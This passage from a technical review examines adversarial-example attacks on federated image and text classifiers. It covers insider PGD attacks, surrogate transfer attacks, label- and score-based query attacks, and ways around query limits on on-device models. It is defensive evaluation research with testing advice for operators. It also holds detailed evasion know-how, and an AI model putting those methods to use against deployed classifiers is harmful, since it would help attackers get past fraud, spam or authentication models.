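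The step rule also matters. *pFedDef* uses the sign of the gradient, as in the calculations above. Many programs for $\ell_2$ attacks instead scale the gradient so that each step's length equals the step size. Ten steps of 0.05 would then move the input by at most 0.5, and a budget of 4.0 would have no effect. Anyone repeating the experiment can check this by measuring the length of the finished changes.

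Several clients can also work together. Kim and colleagues simulated up to three attackers against FedEM, each holding a different one of the three networks. Each attacker computed a change to the same image, and the group sent the victim the image with the average of these changes applied. The attack succeeded more often as more attackers took part.

A single insider could probably do the same thing. In FedEM the server averages the jointly trained networks and returns them to the clients, so an insider holds every network in the victim's mix. It lacks only the victim's mixing weights, three numbers that add up to one. The 13% in the main experiment comes from an attacker who uses the mix fitted to its own data. A more careful attacker could run PGD on an equal mix, or look for an input change that works across many possible mixes, and might push the victim's accuracy lower without any accomplices.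 Personalised methods that keep whole layers private hide more from an insider, so a second client's model would give the attacker new information.

After federated training ends, each client can tune its copy of the model on its own data without sharing the updates, which makes the clients' models differ more. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of this local tuning on adversarially trained FedAvg models. Adversarial accuracy rose with each extra round of tuning, as the models drifted apart. Accuracy on ordinary images rose at first and then fell, because the models overfit their small local datasets. Undefended models should drift apart in the same way, but FedEM's results suggest that moderate differences between undefended models don't protect them very well. The attacker can also keep the last shared model, which all the tuned copies started from, and craft inputs on that instead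 of on its own tuned copy.

### Accuracy on two different sets of images

Kim and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy on the victim's images and adversarial accuracy on the attacker's, so the gap between the two columns partly reflects the different images. This hardly matters for FedAvg, because every client uses the same model and averaging over all pairs of clients covers much the same images in both columns. The attack therefore caused the fall from 93% to 0%.

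For FedEM and local training, the difference in data can be large. By a rough calculation from the settings of the CIFAR-10 split, two images from the same client belong to the same group of classes about 64% of the time, compared with about 33% for two images from different clients. A client's model has therefore seen relatively few examples of many of the classes in an attacker's images, and would misclassify some of those images even if they were unaltered.

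The fall from 76% to 13% under FedEM thus overstates the effect of the alterations, and it makes personalisation look worse than it would if the attacker altered images like the victim's own. The attacker's use of its own mix biases the comparison the other way, since a better attack might have left FedEM below 13%. The published averages don't show which bias is larger.

Using the attacker's data still makes sense for some threats. A spammer wants to get their own messages through, whether or not those messages resemble the victim's usual mail. When clients are this different, reporting the victim's accuracy on the unaltered messages for each pair of attacker and victim is useful, because some pairs will share most of their classes and others almost none.

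### Weak models that look robust

Local training has the highest adversarial accuracy in the CIFAR-10 experiment, at 33%, but its accuracy without an attack is only 38%. Losing only 5 points does not show that the model is secure, because a model that gave the same answer to every image would lose no accuracy under attack.

One way to weigh the two figures is to ask how much of the traffic would have to be adversarial before local training became the better choice. If a share $q$ of the images comes from an inside attacker, FedAvg gets $0.93(1-q)$ of them right and local training gets $0.38(1-q) + 0.33q$. The two are equal at $q = 0.625$. Local training gives more correct answers only if more than five images in eight are attacks. (This takes the published accuracies at face value and treats all mistakes as equally costly. For a bank that loses money only when a fraud gets through, the balance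 would be different.)

The apparent robustness of local models on CIFAR-10 also disappears on other datasets. Their accuracy fell from 29% to 4% on CIFAR-100, from 57% to 19% on CelebA and from 59% to 12% on MovieLens. The clients had exchanged no parameters, yet an attack crafted on one client's model kept most of its effect on another's. The small loss on CIFAR-10 reflects those particular models more than local training in general.

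### A very large budget

Researchers usually use an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, with colour values running from 0 to 1. That budget changes each value by about 2/255 if it is spread evenly over the image. A budget of 4.5 on the same scale is nine times as large.

The comparison depends on the scale, which Kim and colleagues do not state. If the attack worked on images rescaled to a standard deviation of one, a budget of 4.5 corresponds to about 1.1 on the original scale, where the standard deviation for CIFAR-10 is about 0.25. A budget of 1.1 is a little over twice the usual one, and the changes, roughly 5/255 per value, would be hard to see. The published adversarial accuracies could therefore come from either a moderately strong attack or a very strong one.

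A fixed $\ell_2$ budget also means different things across datasets. A CelebA image in this study has more than twice as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same budget of 4.5, if spread evenly, allows a change of only about 13/255 per value on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 21/255 for CIFAR-10. For news articles, the budget limits changes to BERT's representation of the text, so it has no visual meaning and doesn't translate simply into a number of words an attacker could change.

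Large budgets also make attackers harder to compare. On CIFAR-100, Kim and colleagues found that the insider reduced the accuracy of FedEM models to 3% and the outsider reduced it to 2%. Both figures are too close to zero to show how much knowing a related model helps. A tester can find out by running the same attack at several budgets, for example 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 on the 0-to-1 scale, and looking for the range where the insider succeeds and the outsider doesn't. The test should also include random changes of the same length, because a budget is too large to measure an attacker's skill if noise alone ruins the predictions.

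### Whether federated training makes a model more robust

In all these experiments, some clients have an advantage over others because of what they hold. Li and colleagues conclude that a federated model resists an attacker with full access better than a model trained in one place on the pooled data, if both are equally accurate on ordinary inputs.

They trained ResNet50, a large image network, and a small convolutional network (CNN) both ways, with and without adversarial training. In the federated version, ten of the 100 clients took part in each round. The attacker ran ten steps of PGD directly on the finished model. To equalise accuracy, the researchers stopped training early, at about 90% for undefended ResNet50s on CIFAR-10 and about 80% for adversarially trained ones, but they also ran the full training. Each cell below gives accuracy without the attack, then with it.

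| Model and data | Central, stopped early | Federated, stopped early | Central, full training | Federated, full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 90.20%, 0.01% | 90.29%, 0.05% | 95.24%, 0.40% | 92.31%, 0.02% |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 81.23%, 23.27% | 80.05%, 36.44% | 89.46%, 46.09% | 81.05%, 39.11% |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 75.06%, 1.24% | 75.09%, 3.68% | 82.41%, 0.35% | 76.83%, 3.98% |
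| CNN, CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 73.15%, 20.89% | 72.85%, 25.50% | 76.78%, 28.92% | 72.87%, 24.35% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet200 | 55.05%, 3.68% | 55.03%, 13.42% | 65.79%, 8.41% | 60.59%, 15.68% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet200, adversarial training | 50.04%, 31.20% | 50.18%, 38.31% | 55.59%, 32.84% | 54.92%, 41.13% |

The question has little practical importance for undefended ResNet50s on CIFAR-10, because adversarial accuracies of 0.01% and 0.05% amount to one and five of the 10,000 test images. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) reports a similarly low adversarial accuracy, 3.37%, for an undefended, centrally trained ResNet-18. However, its ordinary accuracy of 99.26% is four points above what Li and colleagues got from a larger network, and looks too high for test images.

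The case for federated training rests on comparing adversarially trained models stopped early at equal accuracy, where federated training leads by 13 points on CIFAR-10. But stopping early held back the central model much more. The federated ResNet50 was almost finished, and the rest of its training added one point of ordinary accuracy and less than three points of adversarial accuracy. The central ResNet50 was only half-trained, and the rest of its training added eight points of ordinary accuracy and doubled its adversarial accuracy.

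After full training, the central model leads by seven points in accuracy under attack. Li and colleagues suspect that this lead comes from its higher accuracy on ordinary images. A crude check is to divide each model's accuracy under attack by its ordinary accuracy. The central ResNet50 keeps 52% of its ordinary accuracy (46.09 out of 89.46) and the federated one 48%. For the small CNN, the shares are 38% and 33%. The central models therefore stay slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 even after this adjustment. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference between the ResNet50s either. In each of 400 rounds, 10 of the 100 clients made five passes over their own data, which adds up to about 200 passes over the whole dataset, the same as for the central model.

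The ImageNet200 results support the claim much better. The two fully trained models with adversarial training have nearly the same ordinary accuracy without early stopping, and the federated one is eight points more accurate under attack. The undefended federated model also does better under attack than the undefended central one. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of federation, because Li and colleagues trained the two kinds of model with different optimiser settings. Only the central models used momentum, which carries part of each parameter update over into the next. Ten steps of PGD without restarts is also a fairly weak attack, and a stronger one might narrow the gap. The clients' data were IID, so the results are little evidence about federations whose members hold very different records.

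At least one experiment suggests the opposite. *Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) compares federated and central detectors of unusual electricity use, both trained on clean data. FGSM and PGD, each with a budget of 0.5, changed more of the federated model's predictions than of the central model's. Random noise did little harm to either model, but it was somewhat smaller than the attack perturbations, with a standard deviation of about 0.32. The central detector was also more accurate before the attack, so this comparison has the same difficulty as the CIFAR-10 one.

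The abstract of *Towards Robust Personalized Federated Learning* claims that personalised models are more vulnerable to transfer attacks than centrally trained ones. This claim is partly about access, because a malicious peer in a personalised federation has a model related to the victim's, while a user of a centrally trained service normally has none. Even if both training methods produced equally robust models, the attack would be easier for the peer.

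Federated training is therefore no reason to skip a white-box test. It increases robustness on some datasets and reduces it on others, and without adversarial training, both federated and centrally trained models failed on most attacked images. An operator who isn't allowed to pool the data also can't use a centrally trained model instead, and needs to know the adversarial accuracy of the federated model that users will get.

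### Models that start from public weights

Results from convolutional networks trained from scratch are a poor guide to federations that fine-tune a large pre-trained model. The Fake News experiment does include such a model, BERT, but the attack changes BERT's output and so tests only the small classifier that follows it. Federations that fine-tune also start from public weights that anyone can download. If the clients then train only a few layers, an outsider already has most of the victim's model, and the distinction between internal and external attackers becomes less clear. A test of such a system should include an attacker who has never joined the federation and has only the public starting model.

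## Attacks with a substitute model or with queries

If an app hides the federated model's parameters, the phone's owner can't run PGD on the model directly. But they still have their own training data and can usually see the model's answers. Either can be used to attack the model without its parameters.

### Honest training first, attack later

Li and colleagues tested an attacker that uses only the data held by the clients it controls. Those clients train honestly. After training, the attacker pools their data, trains a surrogate model on it, and runs projected gradient descent (PGD) on the surrogate to create altered inputs. It then submits these inputs to the deployed model.

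When the attacker joins the federation, the target is trained on the same examples as the surrogate, which should make the two models more alike, although the attacker gains no new data.

The main experiments used the same 100-client CIFAR-10 federation, with IID data, and the same ten-step PGD attack as the researchers' white-box tests. The target was a ResNet50 or the small CNN, stopped early, and no client had trained on the attacked images.

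### How much data the attacker needs

The table gives transfer rates for the ResNet50. "Plain" means ordinary central training of the surrogate followed by PGD.

| Clients the attacker controls | Method | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain | 2.5% |
| 1 | Augmentation and pre-training | 36% |
| 2 | Plain | about 3% |
| 2 | Augmentation and pre-training | 48% |
| 3 | AutoAttack | over 80% |
| 7 | Augmentation and pre-training | about 80% |
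| 10 | Plain | 58% |
| 10 | Skip attack | over 80% |
| 20 | Plain | 90% |
| 30 | Plain | 84% |
| 100 | Plain | 69% to 72% |

Without augmentation or pre-training, one or two clients' data are almost useless for training a surrogate to attack the target. Augmentation adds distorted copies of the attacker's images to the training data, and pre-training starts the surrogate from parameters already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. With both, a single client's 500 images are enough to fool the target about one time in three.

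Better attacks on the surrogate also help. AutoAttack runs several different attacks in turn, and the skip attack exploits the shortcut connections in networks such as ResNet50. For AutoAttack, Li and colleagues report a rate of over 80% with three clients and a maximum of 85% with ten in their results, but 81% with five and 85% with seven in their introduction. The number of clients needed to pass 80% is therefore between three and five.

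The amount of data the attackers hold seems to matter more than the number of clients. Li and colleagues repeated the attack on federations of 10 and 30 clients, where each client held a larger share of the same training set. The plain attack reached 90% with two clients out of 10 (10,000 images), five out of 30 (about 8,300) or 20 out of 100 (10,000). With 5,000 images, the rate was over 60% for one client out of 10, over 70% for three out of 30 and 58% for ten out of 100.

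A tester should therefore report how many examples the attacker has as well as how many clients it controls. Controlling 3% of clients means controlling 3 clients in a federation of 100, but 30,000 phones in a federation of a million. It is unclear whether an attacker with 30,000 phones would need 3% of all the data or just a few thousand good examples, because the full CIFAR-10 training set was the same size in every experiment.

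The small CNN was harder to attack, with a transfer rate of 50% when the attacker had 20 clients. The transfer rate followed similar trends on CIFAR-100, ImageNet200 and SVHN (a set of photographed house numbers) as the attacker gained clients.

These rates leave out every image that failed to fool the surrogate. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) had already used a similar ratio, though Li and colleagues present the measure as new. The 2016 paper interpreted the ratio as the target's error rate when the attacker first discards inputs that don't fool its own model. A surrogate trained on 500 images will misclassify many images before any attack, so the attacker has fewer images to choose from than a reader might infer from the percentages.

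### Training the surrogate in a federated way

More training data for the surrogate helps the plain attack only up to a point. With a ResNet50, the transfer rate peaks at about 90%, then falls to around 70% when the surrogate is trained on the entire training set. Li and colleagues suggest that a surrogate trained on little data is too inaccurate to resemble the target, and that once it has enough data, the main remaining difference is that the surrogate was trained centrally and the target by federated learning.

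Early stopping may be another reason for the fall. Training stops when a surrogate with all the data reaches 90% accuracy, but a surrogate with a fifth of the data may never reach that accuracy and so trains for longer.

The attacker can remove the difference in training by simulating a federation on its own computer. It divides the pooled data among simulated clients, trains a copy of the surrogate on each share and averages the copies, round after round. This takes more computation. The simulation raised the transfer rate only slightly when the attacker had few clients, but the rate kept rising with more data and reached 99%.

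When the data is divided IID, the attacker doesn't need to know exactly how the real federation divided it. Li and colleagues compared surrogates that used the same IID division as the target with surrogates that used another random one, repeated the experiment four times and found no significant difference. The result doesn't cover a federation in which each client has its own kind of data.

The next table compares surrogates and targets trained in the two ways, using the full training data for both. Each cell gives the transfer rate, then the transfer accuracy.

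| Surrogate and target | ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | CNN, CIFAR-10 | ResNet50, ImageNet200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated surrogate, federated target | 99.8%, 0.2% | 76.3%, 19.3% | 95.6%, 2.3% |
| Central surrogate, federated target | 71.9%, 24.3% | 56.6%, 30.6% | 54.0%, 22.7% |
| Federated surrogate, central target | 97.7%, 2.0% | 71.8%, 21.6% | 86.7%, 6.5% |
| Central surrogate, central target | 91.5%, 7.4% | 68.2%, 22.6% | 83.1%, 8.3% |

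For the ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, the federated surrogate was nearly as useful to the attacker as the target's own parameters. It reduced the target's accuracy to 0.15%, compared with 0.05% when the attacker ran PGD on the target itself. The surrogate was less effective against the CNN, whose accuracy was 19.3% with the surrogate and 3.7% when the attacker used the CNN's own parameters.

The federated surrogate did better in all three experiments, although similarity in training would favour a central surrogate against a central target. Similarity therefore can't be the whole explanation for these results. Adversarial examples made on the federated models seem to transfer more widely. The cause might be the averaging or the different optimiser settings. Training a central surrogate with the federated settings would help separate the two.

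This is also a reason not to test a federated system with only a central surrogate. On ImageNet200, such a test would give a transfer rate of 54%, but an attacker with the same data and more computing time could reach 96%.

### Part-time clients, unknown architectures and similar data

A real attacker might join training only for a while. Li and colleagues simulated this by attacking the target at different stages, from epoch 40 to epoch 200 (an epoch is one pass over the training data). At each stage, as before, more clients gave a higher transfer rate, though the paper plots these results as curves without stating the values.

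That experiment measures how the target's maturity affects the attack, but it doesn't directly show what happens when the attacker leaves and the other clients keep training. A tester could find out by removing the malicious clients from the pool after round 50 of 400, finishing training without them and then attacking the final model. The malicious clients' data would have shaped only the early versions, and the final model may have lost much of what it learned from that data.

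How often a client takes part could matter too. Over the full 400 rounds, each client in these experiments would take part about 40 times. A phone that takes part only once has very little influence on the target.

The attacker may also not know the target's architecture. Li and colleagues used VGG16, an older image network without shortcut connections, as a surrogate for a ResNet50 target, and then swapped the two. They again report only curves, which show the transfer rate rising as the attacker gains clients. The experiment supports the claim that an attack can work without knowledge of the architecture, but it doesn't quantify how much less effective the attack becomes.

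Li and colleagues also tested whether the attacker needs to take part in the training. Surrogates trained on data from the same distribution, but not used to train the target, transferred less well than surrogates trained on real clients' data. Surrogates trained on CIFAR-100, whose classes are different, were ineffective. They conclude that having some of the actual training data is crucial to the attack.

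The results with pre-training make this conclusion less certain. For one client, augmentation and pre-training raised the transfer rate from about 3% to 36%, and much of that gain may come from ImageNet, which anyone can use. The comparison with non-participants doesn't include a surrogate trained with the same augmentation and pre-training. An outsider who labels 500 of their own photographs and starts from the same public parameters might do nearly as well as a client. A tester can easily include this outsider, and the difference between the outsider's transfer rate and the client's would show how much participation helps an attacker.

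### Estimating the gradient from answers

An attacker with query access does not need training data. The attack works the same way whether the model was trained with federated learning or centrally, because the attacker sees only inputs and outputs.

*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) calls attacks that use the model's probabilities score-based and those that use only its labels decision-based. With the probabilities, the attacker can calculate the loss for any input it submits and so measure the gradient by trial:

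$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ changes only input value $i$, and $h$ is a small number. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so estimating one gradient takes 6,144 queries, and ten steps of PGD take 61,440. Attackers can avoid most of these queries by changing many values at once in random directions and accepting a rougher estimate.

With labels only, small changes to the original image usually reveal nothing, because the label stays the same. The Boundary Attack, which *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced, therefore starts from the other end. It begins with a heavily altered image that the model already gets wrong and moves it closer to the original, keeping only changes that leave the label wrong. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of such attacks, writes the general goal as

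$$\min_{x'} \; \mathcal{D}(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \ne y$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distance between the original and the altered image. The attack counts as a success under a fixed perturbation budget once that distance is within $\varepsilon$.

Many later methods repeat a cycle. The attacker first finds the decision boundary, where the label changes, on the line between the original and the altered image. Halving the interval ten times takes ten queries and locates the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance. The attacker then submits small random variations of the image at the boundary and notes which ones change the label. The average direction of those variations estimates the gradient there, and the attacker moves the image accordingly and starts again.

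*A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (2019) estimates the gradient from the labels the model returns, and its attack fooled Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service. *ADBA* (2024) uses fewer queries because it doesn't locate the decision boundary exactly. It compares two directions at the same distance from the original input, and if only one of them changes the label, that direction is better.

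According to *Query Provenance Analysis*, a successful attack usually takes hundreds to thousands of queries. *DeltaBound Attack* (2022) attempted to stay within 1,000 queries using only the labels the model returns. The attacker needs a new set of queries for every image it wants to alter.

### Using the target to label data

Alternatively, the attacker can use its queries to train a surrogate. It collects unlabelled images, submits them to the target and trains the surrogate on the predicted labels. The surrogate learns the target's mistakes along with its correct answers. According to *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), this should help because an attacker that trains a model only on its own data depends partly on luck for transfer, while one that imitates the target can improve the odds with more effort.

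Li and colleagues compared a query-based surrogate with their own attack, using equal amounts of data. The query-based surrogate had a slightly higher transfer rate than one trained without queries, and a surrogate trained in a federated way beat both at every amount of data. It makes sense that querying helped only slightly, since the target was right about 90% of the time on new images and its labels would mostly match the true ones. An attacker might learn more from each query by designing it to explore the decision boundary instead of submitting an ordinary image.

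Labelling takes one query per image, so one client's worth of images took 500 queries, and the 10,000 images that gave the plain attack a rate of 90% would take 10,000. Li and colleagues consider so many queries impractical, because many services charge for access or look for suspicious queries. But the attacker has to label the images only once and can then craft any number of inputs offline. At 1,000 queries per image, the boundary methods would use 10,000 queries on ten images.

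A client can also combine the two approaches by training a surrogate on its own data, crafting an input offline and starting a short query attack from that input. Li and colleagues expect a limited number of queries to improve their attack but leave the experiment to future work.

### What a query limit changes

Suppose a service allows each account 100 queries a day. The table below compares three attackers with one account each. For simplicity, we assume that every boundary search succeeds after 1,000 queries, that the surrogate trained on the target's labels has a transfer rate of 60%, and that both attackers who use a surrogate submit only inputs that fooled it.

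| Attacker | Before the first attempt | First success | 100 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client with 500 images of its own, transfer rate 36% | No queries | First day | 3 days |
| Outsider who has the target label 5,000 images | 5,000 queries | Day 51 | 52 days |
| Outsider who searches for the boundary for each image | No queries | Day 10 | 1,000 days |

The limit hinders the boundary search most and hardly affects the client. Even at a transfer rate of 36%, an attacker with several suitable images will probably get at least one past the operator's model. With five images that each have an independent 36% chance, at least one gets through 89% of the time. This doesn't help an attacker who needs to get one particular image through.

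An attacker with more accounts can shorten all these times, so the operator has to set limits per person rather than per account, which is difficult if signing up is free. The systems in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) log queries and can slow down or block an attacker, which is a far greater risk for a boundary search than for the client in the first row.

Query limits may not work at all when the model runs on the user's device. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* points out that decision-based attacks also suit a model behind hardware protection on a device the attacker has, such as a phone's authentication mechanism. A sealed federated model is in much the same position, because the device's owner can't read the parameters but can submit inputs to the app for hours.

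This weakens the argument that encryption leaves a client with only its data. The phone's owner can use the model to label 500 images or run a boundary search without paying for queries, and under FedAvg the resulting adversarial inputs should also work on every other phone. An operator who relies on encrypting the model should test it against this attacker, allowing as many queries as the device can process in a few days.

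### Old copies of the model

A client that can read its copy of the model but leaves before training ends has a surrogate that an outsider could not easily build. This copy becomes less like the target as training continues, but no federated study appears to have directly measured how quickly it becomes less useful. Xiong and colleagues report accuracies below 1% for undefended models but don't test former clients separately.

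An appendix by Li and colleagues comes closest. They saved copies of a model during training, crafted adversarial examples on each copy, and tested them on the version that reached 90% accuracy, at around epoch 75.

| Surrogate | Transfer rate |
|---|---|
| Copy from epoch 20 | 90.0% |
| Copy from epoch 40 | 91.5% |
| Copy from epoch 60 | 94.7% |
| Plain surrogate, 30 clients' data | 83.9% |
| Plain surrogate, all clients' data | 68.9% |

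Attacks built on even the oldest copy transferred more often than attacks built on a surrogate trained on all clients' data. However, Li and colleagues list a "white-box" rate of 91.48%, although a model attacked with its own parameters has a transfer rate of 100% by definition. The same number appears in their earlier table as the rate between two centrally trained models. The target in the appendix may therefore have been a central model, so the figures are only rough evidence about federated models.

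Work on centralized training supports the general idea. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) tested adversarial examples from the three preceding epochs on the current model and found that they kept some of their strength. Its method depends on this. It carries each image's perturbation over to the next epoch and improves it there, so adversarial training needs fewer attack steps.

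Clients in small federations rarely have only very old copies of the model. If the server picks 10 of 100 clients at random in each round, a client that stays to the end has an 88% chance of having received the model in the last 20 rounds. A client with several copies can also run PGD on their combined loss, since an input that fools the copies from rounds 300, 340 and 380 is a good candidate for fooling the model from round 400.

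An update after deployment can change the model much more than a few extra rounds of training would. If the operator retrains from a new random start, a former client's copy is no longer an earlier stage of the target model. Retraining alone would probably still not stop that client, because in experiments by Kim and colleagues, an outside attacker who also had only a separately trained FedAvg model fooled undefended models on most images.

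An operator can also make each new version deliberately different. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024) studies this for stolen models, and assumes that each new version will face attacks built from all the earlier ones. Its method adds hidden data distributions to the training, chosen so that adversarial examples transfer poorly from one version to the next. This would be difficult to use in a federation, because the clients do the training and a malicious client could read any hidden data the server sent them.

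To measure how a model copy's age affects the attack, a tester can save the model at several points, such as 10, 50, 100 and 200 rounds before the end of training, and use each copy to craft adversarial examples from the same 1,000 inputs. The tester can then run all of these examples, along with the unaltered inputs, on the final model, the next routine update and a version retrained from scratch.

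## Predicting whether an attack on one model will work on another

Running an attack is the most reliable way to find out whether it transfers. But a federation of 100 clients has 9,900 ordered pairs of attacker and victim, and researchers can't tell from a single test why another attack might transfer better. They have therefore looked for properties of two models, or of two clients' data, that predict transfer.

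### The angle between two gradients

Very close to an input, a model's loss changes almost linearly. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the input and $g_t$ the gradient of the target's. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget who knows only the surrogate moves the input by the full $\varepsilon$ along $g_s$:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{g_s}{\lVert g_s\rVert_2}, \qquad \Delta L \approx \delta^\top g_t = \varepsilon\,\lVert g_t\rVert_2\,\cos\theta$$

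Here $\Delta L$ is the rise in the target's loss and $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived this result in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*. If the surrogate is the target itself, the cosine is 1 and the loss rises by $\varepsilon\lVert g_t\rVert_2$, the white-box maximum. The cosine is therefore the fraction of that maximum that a transferred attack achieves.

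Suppose the budget is 0.5, the target's gradient has length 4 and the cosine is 0.6. A white-box attack raises the loss by 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the transferred attack raises it by 1.2. Whether 1.2 is enough to change the prediction depends on the input's starting loss. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. With two classes, the prediction changes when the loss passes 0.69, where that probability is 50%. An image that the target classifies correctly with 90% confidence starts with a loss of 0.11, so the transferred attack raises it to about 1.31 and succeeds. For this image, the attack would fail only if the cosine were below about 0.29.

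An attacker can also make up for a poor surrogate with a larger budget. At a cosine of 0.6, a budget 1.67 times as large has the same effect as the white-box attack. Even a low cosine is much better than chance, because two random directions among the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image typically have a cosine of about 0.018.

The formula changes for the max norm, which Li and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues use. The attacker then follows the signs of the surrogate's gradient, as in FGSM, and the surviving share is

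$$\frac{\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_{s,i})\,g_{t,i}}{\sum_i |g_{t,i}|}$$

If the signs agree on values that make up 80% of the total size of the target's gradient, the share is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Disagreements on values that hardly affect the target reduce the share only slightly.

Several surrogates that each match the victim only moderately can match it well when combined. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues proved in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) that up to $1/\alpha^2$ mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of $\alpha$ with the same gradient, provided the input has that many dimensions. Three clients' gradients could therefore be perpendicular to one another and each have a cosine of 0.58 with the victim's, and an equal mix of their directions would then point exactly along the victim's gradient. This may be why colluding clients in Kim and colleagues'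 experiments did better when they averaged their changes.

The number of perpendicular changes that transfer varies a lot between networks. Tramèr and colleagues looked for such changes that fooled one digit recogniser, then tried them on another. With two fully connected networks, they found an average of 44 changes per image, of which 25 transferred. With two convolutional networks, only two of 15 transferred.

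### What the angle leaves out

Attacks often transfer better in one direction than the other, even though the cosine between the two models' gradients is the same both ways. In tests by Li and colleagues, inputs made on a federated ResNet50 fooled a centrally trained one far more often than the reverse. In the first-order formula, only the length of the target model's gradient can produce such a difference.

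Demontis and colleagues tested how gradient length relates to robustness, using models that told handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained two versions of each kind of model, one with strong and one with weak regularisation, a penalty that keeps the learned function smooth. Within each kind, the strongly regularised version had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attack. They warn against comparing gradient lengths between different kinds of model. A very confident model can also have a tiny loss gradient without being robust, because cross-entropy is almost flat when the probability of the correct label is close to 1. Measuring the gradient of the difference between the correct class's score and the highest other score avoids this problem.

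An attack is also less likely to transfer if the surrogate's loss changes a lot from one training set to the next, because the attacker may find a weakness that exists only in that particular surrogate. Demontis and colleagues define this variability as the variance of the loss at a given input when the attacker retrains on fresh samples from the same distribution. Simpler, more regularised models therefore usually made better surrogates. High variability may be one reason a surrogate trained on a single client's 500 images does so badly, so a tester who uses one should try several strengths of regularisation.

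All these formulas describe the loss close to the original input. PGD with a large budget moves well beyond that region, so the cosine at the starting point may predict the effect of the last few steps poorly. A tester can also compute the surviving share at points along the attack's path, replacing $g_s$ with the attacker's actual change.

### The distance between decision boundaries

Tramèr and colleagues compare models by how far an input has to move before each one changes its answer. For a direction $d$ of length one, let $N_d(h,x)$ be the smallest distance that takes input $x$ across the decision boundary of model $h$. The inter-boundary distance between two models is

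$$I_d(h_1,h_2,x) = \lvert N_d(h_1,x) - N_d(h_2,x)\rvert$$

The legitimate direction points from $x$ to the nearest real example of another class, and the adversarial direction points to an adversarial example made on $h_1$.

In the digit experiments, the average distance to the attacker's own boundary in the adversarial direction was 1.64. The victim's boundary was another 0.32 away, or 0.63 if the victim had gone through adversarial training. An attacker therefore needed a change of about 1.64 + 0.63 = 2.27 to fool the adversarially trained victim, and the perturbation budget was 5. The attacker used the whole budget instead of stopping at the first error, so the change went past both boundaries.

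Attacks do not always transfer between models. Tramèr and colleagues constructed a variant of the digit dataset on which adversarial examples did not transfer between linear and quadratic models, although both were vulnerable to direct attacks.

Kim and colleagues applied both measures to federated clients on CIFAR-10. In their alignment measure, unlike the cosine, a lower value means that the gradients are more alike.

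| Training | Distance, legitimate direction | Distance, adversarial direction | Gradient alignment (lower = more aligned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FedEM | 6.82 | 4.48 | 0.78 |
| Local only | 24.2 | 24.0 | 1.31 |
| FedAvg, adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FedEM, adversarial training | 8.81 | 32.7 | 0.85 |
| Local only, adversarial training | 26.6 | 33.3 | 1.29 |

Kim and colleagues give no formula for this alignment measure. If it is the angle in radians, 0.78 is about 45 degrees (cosine 0.71) and 1.31 is about 75 degrees (cosine 0.26). If it is one minus the cosine, the cosines are 0.22 and −0.31. A negative cosine would mean that attacking one local model tends to lower another's loss, which seems less likely for models trained on the same task.

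Without adversarial training, both measures rank the three methods in the same order as their accuracy under internal attack, but three methods are too few to establish a relationship. The distances are also hard to reconcile with the attack's budget of 4.5. For FedEM, the average gap is 4.48 on top of the distance to the attacker's own boundary, which suggests that a typical attack should fail, but most succeeded.

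One likely reason is that the distance varied widely across clients. Its standard deviation was 4.81, larger than the average, so some pairs of clients must have been much closer than others. Another is that the formula takes an absolute value, so the result doesn't show which boundary is closer. If the attacker's boundary is 4 away and the victim's is 1 away, the inter-boundary distance is 3, although the victim is easier to fool than the attacker's model. The victim's distance $N_d$ alone is more useful for predicting transfer, because a change along $d$ first fools the victim at exactly that length.

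Adversarial training multiplied FedEM's adversarial distance by seven but barely changed the alignment. Part of the increase may come from decision boundaries moving further from the inputs, which makes every distance larger, including the differences between them. For FedAvg, both measures stay the same because its clients always have identical models, yet adversarial training raised its accuracy under internal attack from 0% to 30%. Similarity between models determines how much of a white-box attack carries over to another model, but not how strong the attack is on the model it was built for.

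### From class distributions to a bound on transfer

An operator who can't compare the clients' models might still know roughly how their data differ. Xiong and colleagues try to connect differences in the data to differences between the models for FedProx, the variant of FedAvg that penalises drift from the global model.

They define transferability as the gap between the losses of the attacker's model $w_A$ and the victim's model $w_V$ on the same adversarial example $x'$. A smaller gap means better transfer. If the loss can change by at most $\iota$ per unit of distance between parameters, then

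$$\lvert L(w_A,x',y) - L(w_V,x',y)\rvert \le \iota\,\lVert w_A - w_V\rVert$$

Both clients start the round from the same global model and take $m$ gradient steps with learning rate $\eta$. At each step, the existing distance between their parameters grows by at most a factor $b$, and the difference between their class distributions adds a little more. Adding up all the steps gives

$$\lVert w_A - w_V\rVert \le \eta\, D \sum_{l=0}^{m-1} b^{\,l}\, G_{m-1-l}, \qquad b = 1 - \eta\mu + \eta\gamma$$

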